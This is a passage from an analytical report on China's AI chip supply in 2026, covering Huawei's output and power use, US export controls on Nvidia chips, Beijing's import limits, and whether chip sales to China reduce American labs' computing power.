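Filling a gigawatt site with Chinese chips would take hundreds of thousands of them. China requires big new data centers to use no more than 1.25 watts in total for each watt that reaches the computers, according to Industry Asia-Pacific's *Rystad Energy forecasts massive growth for China data center capacity*. If Z.ai's gigawatt is the total, about 800 megawatts would be IT power. At 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, as at Horinger, filling the site would take 450,000 to 530,000 Ascends, or about a third of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The site would then have 220,000 to 380,000 H100e, while Abilene has about a million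 on similar IT power.

Z.ai almost certainly doesn't have that many chips. Bloomberg's source said the company has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, which is far fewer. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs and, among the sites they examined closely, found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either they missed Z.ai's site or most of it was still empty. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

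The same problem could affect a much larger program. Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, and to buy at least 80 percent of the technology from Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production line is already running at more than 93 percent of capacity.

### How much power Huawei's chips would use

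Based on Horinger's figures, all of Huawei's 2026 output would need about 3.2 gigawatts of power, including cooling and losses. The 430,000 910Cs would draw about 0.65 gigawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, and the 1.07 million 950-series chips about 1.9 gigawatts at 1.8 kilowatts each, for a total of about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power.

China added about 540 gigawatts of nameplate capacity in 2025, so a year's worth of Huawei's chips would use 0.6 percent of that. Average output is a fairer measure, and the new wind and solar plants alone should supply, on average, about 22 times as much power as the chips need. The estimate for the 950 series depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about an unfinished building, but even if the true figure were twice as high, power would not be a serious problem.

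Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told China Daily that cheap and plentiful power might provide a critical workaround to the American chip restrictions. This is true of the chips China already has, since it has enough electricity to run them all and the power they waste matters little. But if a shortage of chips leaves racks empty, more electricity adds no compute. China also couldn't get much more compute by giving each chip more power if Ascend chips behave like the H100s and H200s that Ujeniya and colleagues tested, which gained little speed above 500 watts.

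Power would matter more if chips became plentiful. Bernstein analyst Qingyuan Lin forecasts that China's supply of less powerful chips used to answer users' queries will exceed demand by 2028, according to Reuters. There was little sign of a surplus in 2026. In September, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

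To match the compute in the chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, Huawei would have to make 26 times as many of its own chips, or about 39 million. Those chips would need about 83 gigawatts, somewhat more than the average output of all the wind and solar plants that China built in 2025. China could probably supply that much power within a few years, but its factories have no prospect of making 39 million such chips in that time.

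## What do the export rules block at the end of 2026, and what gets through?

At the end of 2026, American rules still keep Nvidia's best chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking machines out of China. They allow some sales of the older H200, but Beijing is holding most of those chips back. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. The largest source of new AI chips in China is domestic production, some of which depends on foreign memory bought before the American ban.

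### Two reversals in 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips to almost every country, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Other rules already kept the best chips out of China, so the decision mattered most for countries such as Malaysia, where data centers rent computing time to Chinese companies. Operators there could keep importing Nvidia's chips without a license for another year and a half, unless they had a Chinese parent company.

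US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice in 2025. Nvidia had slowed the chip down to comply with the 2023 rules, giving it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, half the licensing threshold. In April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns, so sales now needed the consent of both governments.

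In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is between six and seven times that of the H20.

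### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they review an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

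| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The new limit is more than four times the 4,800 threshold at which a chip needs a license. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example along with the H200, falls just below the new limit.

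The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. This stops Nvidia from designing a new chip just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and H800 after 2022. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The seller must certify that American buyers will lose no supply. A US-based laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

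Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States to qualify for this review. The US government collects a separate 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the country before going on to China.

The rule is stricter for Chinese companies abroad than at home. Officials will review Alibaba's application for H200s case by case if the chips are for a data center in China, but will start from a presumption of denial if they are for a site in Malaysia.

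### How Beijing limited purchases

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Beijing then decided how many they could import. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors where possible to answer users' requests. This division makes sense if Beijing wants to protect its chipmakers without holding back its AI developers much, because Huawei's chips are weakest at training.

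By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the total computing power of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

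American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia shipped these chips under license, they have already cleared the American controls and need only Beijing's approval.

The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that is about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $15 billion to $21 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of the 600,000 in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the two people may be wrong. The revenue does fit the reported deliveries, which would total 100,000 chips if each of the ten approved companies had received 10,000.

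On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that the company's forecast included no such sales. She did not say why Nvidia had stopped or how long the halt would last. The sales had made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter. If the stockpile in Hong Kong is close to its reported size, the halt makes little difference for now, because China could import several times as many H200s from that stockpile as it has received so far.

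Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that Nvidia can sell without a license. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. Cards with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a license, so each of these can provide at most about 0.3 H100-equivalents. But 3 million of them could have as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes that year.

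Most of the RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese buyers have ordered won't arrive soon. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a weaker source, puts total Chinese orders at 6 million cards and predicts that only tens of thousands will arrive by early 2027, because Nvidia can't make enough. The orders probably exaggerate demand, since buyers who expect to get a fraction of what they ask for have a reason to ask for too much.

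### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent time on chips they could not legally import. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed International, one of the firms that built a business on this, filled data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

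The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts this business in two ways.

One is a license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies building data centers there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

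The other applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the site will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a site starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license then. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the requirement is not a complete ban.

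"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, or 220 B300s, which would fill roughly three of Nvidia's large racks. Data centers that work together as one system count as a single site.

A cluster of 760 H100s can run experiments and serve a modest number of users, but is far too small to train a leading model. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about 10^25 operations to train. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 760 of them running at 30 percent of that speed would take almost 17 months to train it.

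For now, the rule has some large gaps. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Most of the capacity that Chinese companies rent can therefore keep running through the end of 2026, though new shipments to those sites already need a license.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. This could matter a lot to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on these systems. The same chips can also train language models, and an inspector may struggle to tell from outside what a data center is using them for.

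Enforcement will also depend on an agency that may not have wanted the rule. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wall Street Journal that this had never happened before with a Commerce Department rule, and he took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of standing in the way.

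The same document tightens the rules for chip factories. Since January 2025, manufacturers such as TSMC have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in China or has a Chinese parent. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The data center controls don't cover HBM sold separately, which the 2024 controls still cover.

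The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The two countries' trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

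### How much computing power arrives by each route

Nobody publishes a complete count, so the ranges below are rough calculations from published figures. The smuggling and rental figures could be wrong by a large factor.

| Route | H100e in 2026, range | Rough middle |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s that reached the mainland | 30,000 to 200,000 | 90,000 |
| Weaker Nvidia chips sold legally | 100,000 to 400,000 | 200,000 |
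| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 10,000 to 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Chinese chips with foreign memory | 210,000 to 520,000 | 370,000 |
| Chinese chips with mostly Chinese memory | 600,000 to 1,400,000 | 720,000 |
| Chips rented abroad (total in use, not added in 2026) | 100,000 to more than 1,000,000 | Unknown |

The middle estimates, excluding rented chips, add up to about 1.5 million H100e, and Chinese-designed chips provide around 70 percent of that. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the total would rise by about 40 percent.

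The low estimate of the number of licensed H200s assumes that three companies received 10,000 chips each. The middle estimate is based on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales, and the high estimate is the reported limit on Beijing's approvals.

**Weaker Nvidia chips.** Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026. The low estimate, about 100,000 H100e, assumes they were all about as fast as an H20. The middle estimate assumes that Nvidia shipped the same number again in the second half, and the high estimate also assumes that every chip was just under the licensing threshold. Some of these chips may have been H200s, in which case the first two rows overlap.

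**Smuggled chips.** The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The table assumes a similar number in 2026. If they were all B300s instead of H100s or H200s, they would provide almost 500,000 H100e.

Prosecutors have caught only a small part of a trade that size. In a case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, the defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

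Prices suggest that the controls still make Nvidia's chips hard to get. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. That is about $110,000 per chip. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. If those servers hold eight B300s each, they cost about 740,000 yuan per H100e of TPP, almost the same as the H200 servers. Huawei's 910C costs about 145,000 yuan per H100e, not counting the server. The gap is so large that buyers must care about much more than rated speed, including memory, software and the ability to join many chips into one cluster.

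Beijing's policy also raises costs for Chinese companies. Each H200 in a server costs about 500,000 yuan ($74,000) more than it did a year ago, while 600,000 of the same chips remain across the border.

**Chinese chips with foreign memory.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 910Cs should provide about 330,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026, and its Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory another 40,000. If the reports of smuggled memory are wrong, only the old memory stockpile is left, which is enough for about 210,000 H100e. If smugglers brought in twice as much memory as Epoch AI assumes, the total would be about 520,000 H100e.

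Huawei has an uncertain number of TSMC logic dies left for the 910C, but they would be of little use once the foreign memory runs out.

**Chinese chips with mostly Chinese memory.** Huawei's other Ascend 950s should provide about 500,000 H100e and the other Chinese designers about 220,000, though some of those designers' chips probably contain foreign memory too. The low end applies if no Chinese company makes HBM in volume this year, and the high end if the other designers together match Huawei's total output.

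If Megaspeed, which rents chips to Chinese companies, spent between $2 billion and $5 billion on chips, it could have bought 70,000 to 300,000 H100e, depending on models and prices. Other operators also rent to Chinese companies, and there is no reliable public total for rented chips. Chinese companies may well get more Nvidia computing power from rented chips than from all the H200s that have entered the mainland. This would explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council thought the November rule was worth fighting over.

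### Which controls do most of the work

One way to compare the controls is to ask what China would gain if Washington dropped each of them.

Of the export rules, the ban on Blackwell chips probably keeps the most computing power out of China today. Reuters puts China's AI chip market at $50 billion. If Chinese companies spent all of that on B300s at $40,000 each, they would get 1.25 million chips, or more than 4 million H100e. That is nearly three times the middle estimate for all the chips China is getting this year. The calculation assumes that Nvidia could supply the chips and that Beijing would let them in. The second assumption is doubtful given how Beijing has treated the H200, although it might be more willing to admit chips much further ahead of Huawei's.

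US export controls on the H200 now block very little. The US government allows the sales, and there are apparently far more H200s in Hong Kong than the Chinese government has agreed to let into the mainland.

Without the memory controls, Huawei could buy HBM for all of its Ascend 950s and build its 750,000 planned 950PRs as 950DTs instead. This would raise the combined memory bandwidth of the chips it makes in 2026 by almost half, which would help most with generating answers, but it would not make the chips faster at arithmetic. Huawei could also keep making 910Cs until its TSMC dies ran out.

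Lifting the controls on chipmaking machines would add almost nothing in 2026, because a factory needs time to install new equipment and learn to use it well. Over several years it could add more than lifting the memory controls, since better machines would help SMIC make faster logic dies and CXMT make more HBM. Chinese companies also can't get around the machine controls by renting. Smuggling a lithography system is much harder than smuggling a box of chips, because the system can be as large as a bus and needs regular service from its maker.

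The memory controls should have a greater effect in 2027, because Huawei is using up the foreign memory it stockpiled before the ban. Its 910C chips, most of which depend on that stockpile, provide more than a third of its computing output in 2026. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to replace it with memory from CXMT, which is short of the machines it needs, or with whatever smugglers can bring in.

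## Do chip sales to China leave American labs with less computing power?

Selling AI chips to China reduces American labs' computing power only if an American company would otherwise have bought and run those chips, or others made from the same parts. The loss is probably small for chips already in stock. It is larger for newly made chips, because memory and factory capacity were scarce in 2026. The effect on the American lead depends mainly on what China gains.

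### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed giving American buyers first refusal on advanced AI chips. Their bill was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It applied to sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. As Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) describes the Senate text, a company applying for an export license would have had to certify that:

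- it had given public notice and let American buyers purchase the chips first;
- it had no backlog of American requests for them;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would create a backlog within 12 months.

The bill also barred the seller from offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. It covered even the slowed-down H20 chip.

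Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States "cannot use to accelerate American R&D and economic growth" (Tom's Hardware). Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that since 2022 there had been more willing buyers than chips, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that backed the bill, said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead in late 2024 (Cointelegraph).

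Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently told investors that "everything is sold out", but the company said he meant chips for rent in the cloud, not chips for sale. The government took Nvidia's side. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

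None of the leading AI developers, who could have settled the question, took a formal public position on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought they were afraid that Nvidia would put their chip orders last. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they had enough chips.

Nvidia and its critics may have been talking about different H20s, with Nvidia meaning the ones it had already made and its critics meaning new ones. In spring 2025 Nvidia had a large stock of H20s that it could not sell, and shipping those to China would not have delayed anyone's Blackwells. But Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that Nvidia could have made more Blackwells instead of new H20s, because the two chips have the same components and come from the same factories.

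The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defense bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes it as part of a package of noncontroversial amendments, but David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already urged Senate Republicans to drop it (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). The House version of the defense bill had no similar provision. By December the bill had lost support, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), and it did not become law.

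Its successor is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks got into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026. It would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before approving exports of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity (Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Banks' summary doesn't mention a right of first refusal.

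On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan to include this and other chip bills in the final defense package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet voted.

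The same day, Huang testified to Scott's committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

### The argument that Americans could not have switched the chips on

Brookings makes the best-known argument that limited electricity weakens the case for the bill. It says that power, rather than chips, increasingly limits AI in the United States, and it quotes two earnings calls from October 2025. Andrew Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power". Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said her company had not really been short of chips in recent years but "short the space or the power".

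Brookings doesn't say so, but its argument implies that selling China a chip no American company could power would not reduce American labs' computing power. A law reserving that chip for American companies wouldn't help them, because they would be short of electricity rather than chips.

Such a law would also have drawbacks. Brookings expects foreign buyers to offer less if an American company can take over the deal at the last minute, and foreign chipmakers to exploit the public notices in their own negotiations. Brookings also finds the definition of a backlog vague, because it depends on what counts as a standard delivery time. CSIS adds that the paperwork could slow deliveries to both American and foreign customers.

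The evidence for the power shortage is weaker than the argument requires. Jassy added that the bottleneck "may move to chips" at some point, and Hood was describing the past. By January 2026, cloud companies were telling TSMC that a shortage of its chips was holding them back. In March, according to IFP, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Nvidia's two newest chip generations through 2027 and said the company would fall short of demand. Nvidia has since rushed to secure more parts, raising its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

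A right of first refusal would also partly correct for a power shortage. An American company without the power to run a $27,000 chip would usually decline to buy it, and the sale to China could go ahead after the notice period, which was at least 15 business days in the standalone bill (ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*). Under the ban on backlogs, however, orders for buildings that companies only hope will have power would also have blocked exports.

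### Chips in stock and chips still to be made

IFP distinguishes two ways exports can take chips from Americans. Nvidia can sell China existing chips that an American would have bought, or it can use scarce parts and factory time to make chips for China.

The evidence that selling existing H200s to China leaves American labs with less computing power is weak. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in late 2025, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Companies short of electricity have good reason to pass over older chips, so Brookings' argument holds for existing H200s.

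But some American buyers might want H200s if they were cheaper. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered them for about $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. Large American customers may already pay as little as $17,000, so the Chinese price could be either a discount or a markup. The median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, which suggests that there was still demand for the chips.

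New production is different because all leading AI chips need at least some of the same inputs. The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same type of HBM stack, so Nvidia can move stacks between them without any changes by its suppliers. Their logic dies come from closely related TSMC processes, and TSMC says its advanced processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools. IFP reports that logic dies, HBM and packaging were all sold out for at least the first half of 2026.

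CSIS's *Export Controls* argues instead that the H200 doesn't compete with Nvidia's newest chip, the Vera Rubin, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, and there is no practical way to shift production between them. These differences would slow a switch, but SK Hynix and Micron, which make close to 80 percent of the world's HBM, produce the memory dies for both chips on the same process. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 capacity to Vera Rubin while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. CSIS also leaves out the B200, the H200's closest competitor for parts.

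### What one million H200s would use up

IFP estimates that the January 2026 export rule could allow sales of up to about a million H200s. To see what American buyers might give up, suppose Nvidia makes all of them from scratch.

Each H200 has six stacks of HBM with eight memory dies per stack, so a million H200s need 6 million stacks and 48 million memory dies. If the logic die measures about 800 square millimeters, a million of them take up about 11,300 wafers, before allowing for defects and waste at the edges.

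A B200 uses eight stacks, so IFP calculates that the same memory would be enough for 750,000 B200s, which would have 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s. But each B200 also has two large logic dies. If these are about 800 square millimeters each, 750,000 B200s would need 17,000 wafers, 50% more than the H200s. Without the extra wafers, Nvidia could make only 500,000 B200s, and a third of the memory would be left over. IFP's figure is therefore the loss if memory is the only scarce input.

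The newer B300 needs more memory dies, 96 per chip assuming it has eight stacks of 12. The H200s' 48 million memory dies would be enough for 500,000 B300s. The wafers would also be enough for 500,000 if the B300's logic dies are the same size as the B200's.

| Chips made from the same inputs | Number | H100e | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 million | 1.7 GW |
| B200, with extra wafers | 750,000 | 1.7 million | 1.8 GW |
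| B200, without extra wafers | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 1.2 GW |
| B300 | 500,000 | 1.7 million | 1.7 GW |

The power figures assume that the chips draw 700, 1,000 and 1,400 watts respectively, and that servers, networks and cooling raise the total to 2.44 times that, as in Epoch AI's breakdown of a GB200 site. The compute figures are based on TPP, which overrates the B300 because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic.

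The table leaves out packaging. Amkor reportedly packages most of the H200s meant for China, so they may put less strain on TSMC's packaging lines than you would expect from their number. Making the B300s in the table also requires some planning, because memory makers have to decide in advance whether to stack the memory dies 8 or 12 high.

The Blackwell chips would need between 1.2 and 1.8 gigawatts in total. The B300s alone would draw about one and a half times as much IT power as the Stargate site in Abilene. If no American company could find that much power, Brookings would be right and the chips would sit idle.

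Even a company with no spare power could install the new chips in place of old ones. Suppose it has 1.7 gigawatts, all used by a million H100s that draw 700 watts each. Replacing them with 500,000 B300s would raise its compute from 1.0 million to 1.7 million H100e on the same electricity. If it couldn't get those B300s, it would have 700,000 H100e less compute.

But replacement is an expensive way to grow. At $40,000 each, the B300s would cost $20 billion, or about $29,000 for each H100e gained, compared with $12,000 if the company could find new power and keep its H100s running. Companies would probably replace their H100s only if new power was a long way off.

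### Why the average American buyer doesn't matter

Even if many American companies are short of power, exports can still take chips away from the ones that aren't. Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips, American companies with power ready want 1.3 million, and American companies without it want another 700,000. Each chip sold to China is then one fewer for an American company that could have used it, even though about a third of American demand comes from companies that couldn't switch the chips on. If the companies with power wanted only 900,000, Nvidia could export 100,000 chips before any American company lost computing power.

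So the effect on American labs depends on whether companies with electricity available can already get all the chips they want. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they can't, though it isn't conclusive.

IFP estimates that other countries hold about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and American companies also use some of it. An American lab that rents computing time in the Persian Gulf or Scandinavia has less computing power if it can't get chips there, regardless of how much electricity is available in the United States.

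Some of the loss may come as higher prices. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* predicts that Chinese buyers will compete with existing customers and let Nvidia charge more. The largest companies could afford the higher prices, so startups and universities would bear most of the loss. Over several years, Chinese orders could also have the opposite effect by encouraging suppliers to build more capacity. IFP calls its figures maximums because it calculated them assuming that supply can't grow.

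### The promise not to delay American orders

The January 2026 rule turned the main idea of the GAIN AI Act into a condition for export licenses. A company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify, with supporting data, that:

- the exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, for use there, for any of the company's advanced chips;
- factories will not divert capacity to the exports that they would otherwise use to make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

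The promise about delays covers all of Nvidia's advanced chips, so an H200 sale that delayed a Blackwell order would break it. IFP points out that the definition also includes chips for smartphones and video games. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming chips by 30 to 40 percent in 2026 to free up memory for AI. Read literally, the rule would block almost any new H200 made for China while memory was that scarce.

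The condition is looser in other ways. It generally doesn't protect American companies that want chips for sites abroad, though IFP thinks chips that serve users in the United States remotely may count. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule contains no method for measuring diversion. The rule also doesn't require the American customers to have electricity for the chips, so an order for chips that would sit in a warehouse counts as much as an order for a finished building.

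Nvidia can't prove the promise about factory capacity by itself, because it doesn't know what TSMC would do with the freed capacity. The bureau would need evidence from several companies:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Nvidia make these chips before the shortage, or for China? | Production dates for each batch |
| Would an American buy them at this price? | Quotes and refused offers to American customers |
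| Are American orders taking longer? | Delivery times over the past 24 months |
| Who would use the freed capacity? | TSMC's and the memory makers' bookings and waiting lists |
| Could the American buyers run the chips? | Dates when their sites get power |

IFP proposes versions of most of these questions, but not the one about power. Asking about power would let the bureau check whether Brookings' argument holds for each buyer, but it would also give companies a reason to exaggerate how soon their sites will be ready.

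The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to make a similar certification to Congress. Officials would then have to defend the claim themselves, though they would still depend on the companies for data.

### How much American labs lose

The cost to American labs ranges from nothing to more than one for one. These are the approximate losses for each million H200s sold to China, if all the displaced chips would have gone to American users:

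| Situation | American loss (H100e) |
|---|---|
| The chips were in stock, and no American company with power wanted them | Near zero |
| New chips; American buyers have no spare power and keep their old chips | Near zero |
| New chips; American buyers have no spare power but replace old chips | Up to 0.7 million |
| The chips were in stock, and American companies would have bought and run them | 1.0 million |
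| New chips; American buyers have power ready | 1.1 to 1.7 million |

If a quarter of the displaced chips would have gone to foreign users, the losses shrink by a quarter.

The first row probably fits existing H200s best, because American demand for them had nearly disappeared. The last row is the most likely for new H200s, as long as TSMC and the memory makers can't fill their orders. The power argument is therefore a reasonable defense of selling existing stock, but it doesn't justify making more chips nearly as well.

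The actual losses have been small because the quantities have been small. IFP thinks the 250,000 H200s Nvidia made in early 2026 probably diverted capacity from American buyers. Their memory could have gone into about 190,000 B200s, with a total computing power of about 430,000 H100e. That is roughly 2 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia said in March that it was restarting H200 production, so the final figure could be higher.

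American buyers lose supply when Nvidia makes chips for China, even if China never receives them. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have already used memory and wafers that could have gone into Blackwells. If Beijing let them in, American labs would lose only the chance to use those H200s, which few of them seem to want. Keeping them out would limit China's computing power, but it would not give American labs more Blackwells.

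## How did electricity become part of American AI race policy?

In 2025, American policymakers began to treat electricity as part of the AI race with China. A year earlier, a more common worry was that a power shortage at home would push the largest data centers to countries such as Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Washington has responded mostly by speeding up federal permits and pressing grid operators to connect large users sooner. By early December 2026, most of the changes to grid connections were still proposals.

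### The 2024 forecasts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted a single training cluster of 100 gigawatts by about 2030. The cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity production. He expected power to be the hardest part to supply and warned that China was better at building generating capacity, having added about as much in ten years as existed in the entire United States. But China would also need chips to use that power, and Aschenbrenner thought it had a reasonable chance of making enough with a 7-nanometer process.

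The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a more modest forecast the same year, that developers would need clusters with about a million accelerators and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fivefold a year. IFP calculated that training for longer and using chips more efficiently could provide at most an 11-fold increase, or about 18 months of growth, after which developers would need bigger clusters.

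IFP worried that American companies would build these clusters abroad. One American-owned company had already pitched a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil. IFP's summary describes China as a country that might steal American models, but not as one with more electricity. IFP also reasoned that power was the main technical barrier particular to the United States, because chip shortages affected data centers everywhere. This reasoning works for a comparison with Brazil, but not with China, where export controls made the chip shortage much worse.

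### The presidential orders of 2025

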